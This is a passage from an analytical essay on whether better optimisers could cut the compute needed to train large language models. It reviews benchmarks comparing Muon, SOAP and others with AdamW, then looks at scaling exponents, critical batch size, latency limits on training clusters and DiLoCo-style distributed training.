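Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on Llama-style models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is 1 to 8 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Many earlier papers had claimed that a new optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected weak baselines, because several of those papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3's recipe. For a 100-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast, enough to account for the whole claimed advantage.

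To avoid this, they tuned every optimiser separately. On the smaller models they changed one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They then identified the settings whose best values depended on scale and tuned only those on further combinations of model size and amount of data. A full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted formulas to the best values found so far and extrapolated. They measured each optimiser's gain by calculating how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match its final loss.

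No optimiser beat AdamW by more than about 1.4x. The matrix-based ones beat it by roughly 1.3x on models of up to 520 million parameters, but by only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Their lead over NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW, had also largely disappeared at that size. The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 193 billion tokens averaged 66.98 across ten benchmarks, against 67.15 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

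If that trend continued, AdamW's measurable waste would vanish in large runs and premise 3 would look false. But the 1.1x figure is close to the smallest gain the experiment can detect. Under the scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, training on 10% more tokens lowers loss by only about 0.005 at 193 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues counted any configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss as near-optimal when they decided which settings needed retuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW was also the only optimiser whose extrapolated settings they checked with a full search. Slightly worse settings for Muon could have hidden much of its gain.

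The gain from matrix-based optimisers shrank as models got larger, but at a fixed model size it grew with the number of tokens per parameter, though SOAP overtook Muon at the highest ratios. Developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter, so extrapolating from model size alone may mislead.

### Larger gains on sparse models

Two studies from 2026 used mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their training compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, those each token uses, rather than the total number.

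Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, trained models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD, the team's own variant (1.94 to 2.11). The largest model averaged 45.2% on five benchmarks when trained with AdamW, 47.6% with Muon and 48.7% with MuonMD.

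MuonMD holds the length of each weight matrix fixed, treating the matrix as one long vector, and learns a separate scale for each row and column. Fixing the length prevents a gradual slowdown in training. Normalisation layers often cancel the overall size of a matrix, so only its direction matters. Steps tend to be roughly at right angles to the weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step at right angles makes them longer. Without a fixed length, weights that start at length 1 reach $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.01} \approx 1.41$ after a hundred such steps of 0.1. A step of 0.1 then turns the weights by about 0.07 radians instead of 0.1, so training slows down even though the learning rate is unchanged.

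The narrow confidence intervals don't account for badly chosen settings, the most likely source of error, because Hägele and colleagues obtained them by resampling points on the fitted curves. They tuned each optimiser's learning rate on the smallest model and used rules to transfer it to the others. They say they had not verified that the rule for AdamW and Muon held exactly in their setup.

Khona and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA compared Muon with AdamW at a much larger scale. One model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, 8 billion of them active, and trained on 1 trillion. Each run used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of Chinchilla's compute. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models. On the larger one, it did so with batches of 50 million tokens, twice the size of AdamW's. Benchmark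 results were mixed. The larger model scored higher on coding with Muon than with AdamW (63.5% against 59.0%), but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

They didn't convert the lower loss into a compute saving. Still, these runs used about eight times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run at which Wen and colleagues' fit predicted that Muon would fall behind. The two results may be compatible, because the 30-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found larger gains with more tokens. According to NVIDIA, developers have also used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models. That suggests the developers expect a gain at scale, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

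### Why the studies disagree

Batch size explains part of the disagreement. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using 11 optimisers. Two optimisers that are not matrix-based performed best in their largest dense setting: AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces gradient noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 20,000 to 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that average out the noise.

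This can't be the whole explanation, because the 720-million-parameter models used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues point out that these models also used lower learning rates, 0.001 to 0.002, while their own searches favoured 0.004 to 0.008 for a model of similar size. Semenov and colleagues tuned their settings for runs of roughly 20 tokens per parameter and reused them for longer runs. When they retuned a small model for a longer run, SOAP and a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all the weights came closer to AdEMAMix's performance.

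*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that transferring settings from small models to large ones is harder to get right than tuning small ones, and that errors in the transfer can make a gain appear to shrink with scale. Ramani and Jain (2026) report in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that, with learning rate and weight decay scaled properly, the same group found a gain of about 1.4x over AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, the gain fell to 1.1x over roughly the same range.

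Three of the four researchers who ran that benchmark have since attributed some of the shrinkage to weight decay. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) say in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the advantage of matrix-based optimisers shrinks as models and datasets grow under standard, constant weight decay. They replaced weight decay with a method that fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update, much like the fixed length in MuonMD. Muon then trained 20 to 30% faster, measured in tokens, than baselines with weight decay, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

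The measured saving also depends on the model's architecture and training data. For *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. On models in the style of OLMo, an open model family, training on one token with Muon was worth training on 2.08 tokens with AdamW, and the figure for SOAP was 2.57. On Llama-style models trained on a different dataset, the figures were 1.41 for Muon and 1.75 for SOAP. Muon's gain changed more between these two setups than it fell across the full range of model sizes that Wen and colleagues tested.

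When Volkova and colleagues measured training in seconds on eight chips instead of in tokens, the factors for the OLMo-style models fell to 1.01 for Muon and 1.44 for SOAP. In that fit, a model trained with Muon also behaved as if it were 22% larger, so Muon still had some advantage. These figures depend heavily on the software.

Memory and communication between chips are bigger obstacles than the extra arithmetic. Developers can split AdamW's calculations across chips weight by weight, while Muon and SOAP need a whole matrix at once. If each step takes 10% longer, a 1.1x saving in tokens saves no time. As for the arithmetic, one round of Newton–Schulz on a square matrix with $m$ rows takes three matrix multiplications, or $6m^3$ operations. Training that matrix on a batch of $B$ tokens takes $6m^2B$, so five rounds add a fraction $5m/B$. With $m = 4{,}096$, this is about 4% for batches of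 half a million tokens and less than 0.1% for batches of 25 million.

The word "savings" is ambiguous because the percentage can be relative to either optimiser's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports compute savings of about 40% over AdamW for a new optimiser called ADANA. By the paper's definition, AdamW needs about 40% more compute than ADANA, so switching to ADANA reduces compute use by about 29%.

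| Study | Models | Choice of settings | Measure | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13–1.2 billion parameters | Searches on smaller models, formulas for the largest | Tokens | About 1.3x, falling to 1.1x |
| Semenov and colleagues | 0.12–0.72 billion | Searches on short runs, reused for longer ones | Loss at equal tokens | Depends on batch size and run length |
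| Volkova and colleagues | 0.05–1.5 billion | Search on the smallest, then learning rate only | Tokens | 1.41x or 2.08x |
| Hägele and colleagues | 0.27–0.81 billion active | Learning-rate search on the smallest, then transfer rules | FLOP | 1.55x |
| Khona and colleagues | 3 and 8 billion active | Equal average size of weight changes | Loss against tokens | Lower loss, no factor given |

None of these studies both tuned the two optimisers thoroughly and tested a model with more than about a billion active parameters. The evidence seems to best support a gain of 1.1x to 1.6x for Muon over a well-tuned AdamW, and 2x is plausible for the newest variants. It is not yet known whether the gain holds in frontier runs.

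### A better constant or a better exponent?

An optimiser that makes compute $g$ times as effective at every scale changes the reducible loss from $KC^{-a}$ to $K(gC)^{-a}$, leaving the exponent $a$ unchanged. If an optimiser increases $a$, its gain grows with compute.

Suppose two optimisers perform equally well at some starting budget, but reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.10 for one and 0.11 for the other. After compute grows by a factor $s$, the better optimiser has cut its reducible loss by a factor of $s^{0.11}$. The other needs $s^{1.1}$ times the starting budget to match it, so the better optimiser saves a factor of $s^{1.1}/s = s^{0.1}$ in compute. This saving reaches 2x after a thousandfold increase in compute and 4x after a millionfold increase. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for frontier training compute, 5 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes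 a little over four years.

Exponents are very hard to measure accurately enough to settle this. Volkova and colleagues first fitted a separate scaling law to each optimiser. The exponent for data was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which, taken literally, means AdamW makes better use of extra data. But removing a single run from the dataset could change the constants drastically, and AdamW's $A$ was 4,966, give or take 4,612. Several very different sets of constants fitted the same runs almost equally well.

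They then gave all the optimisers the same exponents and fitted only two factors to each, one for model size and one for data. When they fitted this shared law on models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the error was less than half that of the separate laws. This is only weak evidence for a constant gain, because the shared law assumes equal exponents. On the existing Muon runs with OLMo-style models, however, the shared law's error was more than 25 times that of the separate fit.

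The mixture-of-experts experiments support the same conclusion without this assumption. Hägele and colleagues fitted each optimiser separately and found nearly identical exponents of about 0.05, so the gains of 1.55x and 2.01x were almost entirely shifts in the scaling curve, with little change in its slope. (Their exponent is lower than the one in the example partly because they fitted the total loss, including the part that scaling cannot remove.) Their runs span less than two orders of magnitude in compute, so they could have missed small differences between the exponents.

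*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports, by contrast, that ADANA's advantage over AdamW grows with scale, while Muon's diminishes. If independent tests with equally careful tuning confirmed this, the growing advantage would matter more for long-range forecasts than another constant twofold saving in compute.

#### What simplified models add

Ramani and Jain claim a much larger effect. They studied regression on fixed random features, a convex problem where only the output weights are trained. On data statistically roughly similar to language, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Natural gradient, which corrects completely for curvature in this problem, also reached 0.31.

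If the exponent rose from 0.16 to 0.31 in language models too, Muon's advantage, counted in parameters, would grow nearly eightfold with every tenfold increase in model size. Real comparisons show nothing like that growth. Part of the gap between the two exponents probably comes from unfinished training, since gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every size while the program solved the natural-gradient case exactly. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to language models.

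In another simplified model, the exponent for optimal data scaling doesn't depend on the optimiser. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained a single layer to copy another layer's choice among 128 classes. They split the loss into a part from predictions that point the right way but aren't confident enough, which shrinks as the weights grow, and a part from weights that point in a slightly wrong direction. With SGD, both parts fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −1/3. With Adam, the first part fell faster, with an exponent of −0.48, and the second hardly fell, with an exponent of −0.08.

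A higher learning rate reduces the first part and increases the second, so Adam's best learning rate falls as the budget grows. When Lee and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, SGD and Adam both had an exponent of 0.341, although they appear to scale differently in single runs. Seven optimisers, including Muon, were consistent with the same one-third law. The experiment is very small, but it shows that a study that doesn't retune as it scales up can report a difference in exponents that tuning would remove.

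That warning also applies to *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026), which reports exponents of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD in very small Transformers trained at constant learning rates. The difference is plausibly real, since SGD learns rare words slowly. But developers of language models abandoned plain SGD long ago, so the trend that forecasters extrapolate already includes most of that improvement.

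In theory, a better optimiser can change the exponent, at least on simple problems. Volkova and colleagues analysed a convex quadratic with infinitely many directions of ever lower curvature, where the loss under gradient descent falls as the number of steps to some power $-\omega$. Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum, improves the power to $-(\omega + 1)$. However, their analysis uses exact gradients, and noise can remove much of the benefit of acceleration.

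*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how many independent dimensions a network's internal representations use as its layers get wider. By one of its measures, this number grew as a power of width, with an exponent of at least 0.80 with Muon and at most 0.44 with AdamW, whatever the learning rate. Networks trained with Muon evidently use the extra width differently, but so far this hasn't produced an equally large difference in how loss scales.

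### What the savings are worth

Because the scaling exponents are small, even a large saving in compute improves loss only modestly. With exponent $a$, a $g$-fold gain in compute efficiency multiplies the reducible loss by $g^{-a}$. The table uses exponents of 0.10, a round value, and 0.18, which follows from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The last column shows how long frontier training compute takes to grow by the same factor $g$, at a rate of 5 times a year.

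| Gain over AdamW | Share of AdamW's compute wasted | Cut in reducible loss, exponent 0.10 | Cut in reducible loss, exponent 0.18 | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 9% | about 1% | 1.7% | 3 weeks |
| 1.4x | 29% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.5 months |
| 2x | 50% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 5 months |

A 2x gain would halve the cost of a training run, which would save a lot of money, and it would be a clear example of the waste in premise 2. It matters less for a forecast, because a one-off doubling moves the curve by about five months. To change a ten-year projection substantially, developers would need a much larger constant gain, repeated gains or a better exponent.

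### The distance to the best possible optimiser

All these comparisons are against AdamW, so they give only a lower bound on the compute AdamW wastes. If the best known optimiser is twice as efficient as AdamW, at least half of AdamW's compute is avoidable, but the best possible optimiser could be three times as efficient as AdamW or a thousand times. The same limitation affects premise 3. Muon's lead over AdamW could shrink with scale because AdamW is getting closer to the best possible optimiser, or because both are getting further from it.

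Wen and colleagues found that three matrix-based methods, Muon, SOAP and Kron, gave similar gains despite their different update rules, and ended at similar losses after long training. They might all be close to the limit of what correcting for curvature can achieve. Or they might share a weakness, since all of them take small steps based on recent gradients and none searches for a different valley. Experiments with Gauss-Newton, a fuller correction for curvature, give a better idea of how much more this approach could gain.

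The scaling law roughly indicates the room for improvement. At Chinchilla's size, the term $B/D^{\beta}$ is about half of the reducible loss. An optimiser that removed this term entirely, with the same model and tokens, would lower the loss about as much as a fortyfold increase in compute. No real optimiser could do that, because part of the term comes from information that the training text doesn't contain. The calculation also excludes any extra loss from settling in a poor valley, which would be absorbed into $E$ or $A$.

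The measured savings also don't point to non-convexity in particular. Matrix-based optimisers gain by evening out progress between strong and weak directions, which helps just as much in a convex problem with uneven curvature. Volkova and colleagues derived a scaling law of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' from a convex quadratic alone. An optimiser that reached far better weights by crossing between valleys of the loss would be direct evidence for premises 1 and 2 together, but none of the methods in these benchmarks works that way.

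## Sequential steps and the useful size of one training cluster

A better optimiser can also help by finishing training in fewer steps, even if it saves no arithmetic. Each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step produced, so more chips can share the work within a step but can't run consecutive steps at the same time.

For a given model, dataset and deadline, adding chips therefore barely helps beyond a certain number. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that training absorbs all available compute. To make use of spare chips, a developer has to train a bigger model, use more data or start other runs.

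### How large a batch is worth using

The easiest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch. Each chip computes a gradient on its own examples, and the training program averages the results. While the gradient estimate is mostly noise, doubling the batch improves it enough to roughly halve the number of steps. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch mostly just doubles the work. The critical batch size marks the change between the two.

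Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured it for models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained with Adam. They set a target loss for each model and counted the steps needed to reach it with different batch sizes. The counts fitted a simple curve:

$$Y = a + \frac{b}{B}$$

$Y$ is the number of steps and $B$ the batch size, here in sequences of 512 tokens. However large the batch, training takes at least $a$ steps, and however small the batch, it takes at least $b$ sequences. For the largest model, $a$ was about 3,900 and $b$ about 43 million, which gives these values:

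| Batch size in tokens | Steps to the target loss | Data used, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 173,000 | 1x |
| 1.3 million | 21,000 | 1.2x |
| 5.7 million | 7,800 | 2x |
| 8.4 million | 6,500 | 2.4x |
| Unlimited | 3,900 | Unlimited |

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would give. For this model it is 1.3 million tokens. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues used a looser definition, the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. This is equivalent to $b/a$, or 5.7 million tokens for the same curve, so two studies can agree on the curve and still report very different critical batch sizes.

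The critical batch size grew mainly with the amount of data. Ten times as many tokens made it about three times as large (an exponent of 0.47), while ten times as many parameters, with the data held fixed, added only about 22%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this law to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, staying 20% below the critical value to be safe. Extrapolated to 20 trillion tokens of data, the law gives a critical batch size of about 31 million tokens. This figure is only a rough guide, because 20 trillion tokens is some 800 times more data than Zhang and colleagues used in their longest runs.

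Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, suggest why better-trained models can use larger batches. The closer a model's predictions are to the true probabilities, the more text it takes to detect the remaining error, and so to compute a useful gradient. They conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. This seems to underestimate how fast the critical batch size grows. Zhang and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model on amounts of data that differed by a factor of 14. By their law, the critical batch size grows by a factor of 3.5 over that range. With the scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, reducible loss would fall by a factor of only about 1.6, so the conjecture would imply that the critical batch size grows by only that factor.

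A limit on useful batches doesn't require a non-convex loss. Zhang and colleagues also analysed SGD on linear regression, which is convex. In their setting, the curvature of the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-p}$, and that direction's share of the initial error falls as $i^{-q}$. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the critical batch size grows with the amount of data $D$ as

$$B^* \propto D^{\,1 - p/\min(q,\,2p+1)}$$

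For example, it grows as the square root of $D$ when $p = 1.5$ and $q = 3$. If $q$ is no larger than $p$, it doesn't grow, and the best strategy is to take as many small-batch steps as possible. So some convex problems are worse suited to large clusters than language models are.

### Fewer steps with a fuller correction for curvature

Uneven curvature also increases the number of sequential steps training needs. Larger batches can't fix this, because plain gradient descent is slow on a loss surface shaped like a badly stretched bowl, even with exact gradients. Matrix-based optimisers correct for only part of the curvature. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much the Gauss-Newton method, a much fuller correction, would improve on this, using Llama-style models with 45 million and 150 million parameters.

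Each Gauss-Newton step starts by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current weights, as if the slope of every output would stay the same when the weights moved. The usual loss for language models is convex in the network's outputs, so a quadratic approximation to it turns the whole problem into a convex bowl. The lowest point of the bowl is

$$w^* = w - \left(J^{\top} S J\right)^{-1} g$$

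where $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, $S$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $g$ is the gradient. The method ignores the curvature of the network itself, which can be negative and would make the approximation fall without limit in some directions.

The matrix in brackets is far too large to build, so Abreu and colleagues used Muon to search for the bottom of the bowl instead. They then tried several distances along the line from the old weights towards the solution and kept the one with the lowest true loss. This line search was essential for stable training.

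To find the smallest possible number of steps, they trained the larger model to a loss of 3.25 with each optimiser, using batches well above that optimiser's critical size. All the runs started from a checkpoint trained briefly with AdamW.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps to a loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
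| Muon | 40 million | about 860 |

SOAP took 5.4 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton, and Muon took 16 times as many. The layerwise version of Gauss-Newton minimises a separate bowl-shaped approximation of the loss for each layer while holding the other layers fixed. It needed about 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, so most of the gain doesn't depend on how layers interact. That is encouraging for practical optimisers, since SOAP and Muon also treat each layer separately.

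These counts do not reflect the amount of data used. Fifty-four steps of 240 million tokens use 13 billion tokens, more than four times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. When every method had the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger batches. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton still reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW's loss was above 4.4, up from 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million. The demonstrated gain is therefore mainly in parallelism. If anything, Gauss-Newton needs more total operations, since the implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

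Abreu and colleagues used Muon inside each step, so they treated ordinary Muon with small batches as the best result their method could reach. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown a large saving in tokens. The tie with SOAP suggests that fuller curvature correction would save few more tokens at ordinary batch sizes, but a better way of solving each bowl might change that.

The implementation doesn't shorten the sequence of calculations either. Muon worked through each bowl in batches of about 131,000 tokens, one after another, so a single step on 240 million tokens contained about 1,800 smaller steps. The 54 steps together contained nearly 100,000 of these. Abreu and colleagues present the study as a target for optimiser designers, not as a usable optimiser. Using it to speed up training would require a way to solve each bowl with many chips working at once.

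#### What 54 convex problems say about non-convexity

If the network's outputs were linear in its weights and the loss were quadratic, one exact step on enough data would finish the training. Training needed 54 steps, which gives a rough idea of how often the linear approximation became too inaccurate to use. That number is probably an overestimate, since Muon didn't solve each quadratic problem exactly and each batch was only a sample of the text. Abreu and colleagues also tried keeping the full loss on the linearised network, which is still a convex problem. This made little difference, so the remaining obstacle seems to be the network's own curvature.

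A few dozen convex problems can replace this search, so it doesn't look much like the worst cases in optimisation theory. This is some of the best evidence against premise 2, or at least the version in which non-convexity accounts for most of the compute. But the evidence comes from one small model and, like the optimiser benchmarks, can't rule out a much better solution elsewhere.

### Seconds per step

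Suppose a developer wants to train on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used batches of about 4 million tokens. At that size the run takes 5 million steps, and each must finish in about 1.6 seconds. With batches of 40 million tokens, the run takes 500,000 steps, and each can take about 16 seconds.

If the model has 500 billion parameters, the run takes $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. About 19,000 chips, each delivering a useful $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, could finish it in 90 days. The batch size doesn't change the number of chips needed, but it determines how much work each chip has between synchronisations. Each chip processes only about 200 tokens per step with a batch of 4 million tokens, and about 2,000 with a batch of 40 million.

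To use 100 times as much compute in the same 90 days, on ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the developer would need a cluster of 1.9 million chips. If the batch triples from 4 million to 12 million tokens, in line with the law of Zhang and colleagues, the number of steps still more than triples, and each must finish in under half a second. Each step then has only about six tokens per chip, so the chips have to divide up the model as well as the data and exchange intermediate results many times within every step.

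### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Several chips can share one layer by splitting its weight matrices between them. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication is proportional to the volume of a block whose sides are the two widths of the layer and the number of tokens. The data that chips must move is roughly proportional to the block's surface area. If every side is halved, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation. NVIDIA's H100 needs blocks of about 900 on a side to keep its own memory bandwidth from slowing it down.

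Chips can also hold different layers and pass the batch along like an assembly line. With eight stages and an undivided batch, seven stages are idle at any moment. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle time to 18%, but makes each piece smaller. A newer schedule can remove the idle time, though it still needs about twice as many pieces as stages. Larger batches make this easier because they can be cut into more pieces of a given size.

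Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these trade-offs for runs lasting three months, searching for the fastest way to divide each run among its chips. For dense models on H100s, chips fell below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. For sparse models, the threshold was $7 \times 10^{28}$. Better hardware or faster growth in batch size would raise it:

| Assumption, dense models on H100s | FLOP at which efficiency starts to fall |
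|---|---|
| Baseline | $2 \times 10^{28}$ |
| All delays ten times shorter | $1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Fastest links between all chips, not only within groups of eight | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both improvements | $5 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Baseline hardware, faster growth in batch size | $3 \times 10^{33}$ |

Beyond the threshold, extra chips still speed up training, but each contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency might fall as the fourth root of the number of chips. If so, 16 times as many chips would give 8 times the speed. Runs beyond the threshold would therefore be more expensive but still possible.

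#### The latency wall

A harder limit comes from delays that adding hardware cannot shorten. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds to start and finish, and so does a message between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the two together. In each training step, a model with 100 blocks must go through this pair of operations four times per block, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

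About 2.2 billion steps of that length fit into 90 days. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process 8.6 quadrillion tokens, which is compute-optimal for a model with about 430 trillion parameters. Training that model would take $6ND = 2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, the largest dense run that could finish in time under these assumptions, even at very low efficiency. The 1.6-second steps in the earlier example are over 400 times longer than this minimum.

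The study's abstract rounds the two limits to $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives the simulation results of $2 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{31}$. At the 2024 growth rate, training runs would reach the first limit around 2027 and the second around 2031.

Cost and data may limit training runs before latency does. A run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens for training by 2030, and a run at the latency wall would need an amount towards the top of that range.

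#### How much depends on batch size

In the simplified formulas behind these estimates, both limits grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so batches ten times larger would raise them a hundredfold. Small errors in the assumptions therefore change the estimates a lot, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard their latency estimates as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

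Their baseline has batch size growing as the sixth root of training compute. The last row of the table instead uses an exponent of 0.33 from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Zhang and colleagues' law falls between the two. In compute-optimal training, tokens grow as the square root of compute, so its exponent of 0.47 for data becomes about 0.24 for compute. A thousandfold increase in compute would allow batches about 5 times larger under this law, compared with 3 times in the baseline and 10 times with DeepSeek's exponent. DeepSeek's figure deserves less weight because it describes the batch size that gives the lowest loss, which may not grow at the same rate as the critical batch size.

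Some developers already use batches much larger than 4 million tokens. NVIDIA did so for the larger of the two sparse models in its comparison of Muon and AdamW. It isn't clear whether those batches were below the critical size, but they make the baseline look pessimistic.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted in 2024 that optimisers using fuller curvature information would ever be practical in frontier runs, but noted that such optimisers might greatly increase the critical batch size. The Gauss-Newton results support the second point. On the 150-million-parameter model, AdamW gained little from batches beyond about 4 million tokens, while Gauss-Newton was still gaining at 40 million. If that tenfold difference held in large models, and someone removed the sequential work inside each step, the data-movement threshold might rise to around $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. A better optimiser would then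 make larger clusters more useful, whereas people usually expect efficiency improvements to make them less useful.

### Training that synchronises rarely

Ordinary training averages gradients across all the chips at every step. Suppose two sites train the 500-billion-parameter model together. Its gradients take a terabyte in 16-bit numbers, and each site must receive about that much whenever they synchronise. Synchronising every 1.6 seconds requires a link of about 5 terabits per second. Distance is a smaller problem, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

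Batches of 40 million tokens would reduce the requirement to about half a terabit per second, because the sites would synchronise a tenth as often. DiLoCo, a method designed for distributed training, goes further by letting the sites' weights drift apart for a while. Each site, or worker, starts from shared weights $w$ and takes perhaps 100 ordinary steps on its own data. The workers then average the changes they have made and use momentum to update the shared weights:

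$$s = \text{average of } (w - w_{\text{worker}}), \qquad m \leftarrow \mu m + s, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\mu m + s)$$

Both sites restart from the new $w$. If they synchronise once every 100 steps, they need a link of only about 50 gigabits per second.

The momentum in the outer update matters as much as the averaging, because it amplifies steady movement much more than back-and-forth movement. With $\mu = 0.75$ and $\eta = 0.8$, if the workers keep moving in the same direction, the shared weights eventually move 3.2 times as far in each round as the workers did. In a direction where their movement reverses every round, the shared weights move only about 1.1 times as far.

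Training should become less efficient as the workers' weights drift apart, and older methods that average those weights do need more tokens than ordinary training. DiLoCo unexpectedly did better than AdamW. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, tested why by varying the number of workers. DiLoCo beat AdamW even with several workers but performed best with one. Evidently its advantage comes from the outer momentum and hides the inefficiency of splitting the run. A fair measure of that inefficiency would compare several workers with one worker using the same outer update, rather than with plain AdamW.

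Kallusky and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed the one-worker version into an optimiser called SNOO. On Llama-style models of up to a billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute as SNOO to reach the same loss. In larger internal experiments, up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the gain was roughly 1.5x to 2.5x and grew with scale. The Llama-style comparison may overstate SNOO's advantage because it used an AdamW learning rate of 0.0003 at every model size, less than a tenth of the best rate Wen and colleagues found for a model of about half a billion parameters. Kallusky and colleagues did search for the best rate, but they also tried up to 27 combinations of SNOO's own settings at each size.

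Training still requires a chain of sequential steps when workers synchronise only rarely. If four workers each use batches of 4 million tokens, they process 16 million tokens for every step in the chain, and adding more workers eventually brings diminishing returns, much as enlarging the batch does. But the workers no longer need to share a building, a fast network or a power supply, so we can't infer the size of the largest site from a forecast of the largest training run alone.

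## Search in reinforcement learning and in research experiments

Gradient descent on text is a search only in a loose sense, because the program follows the slope and never tries alternatives. Developers also spend compute on literal search, trying many things and keeping what works. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. In research, developers train many models to find out how to train the one they will release. Both kinds of search can easily use spare chips, because separate attempts or experiments can run at the same time, unlike the steps of a single training run.

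### What a rare success costs

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it generates an average of 10 million tokens for each useful example. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, a third of what training on a token takes. Generation alone therefore takes as much arithmetic per useful example as training on more than 3 million tokens of ordinary text.

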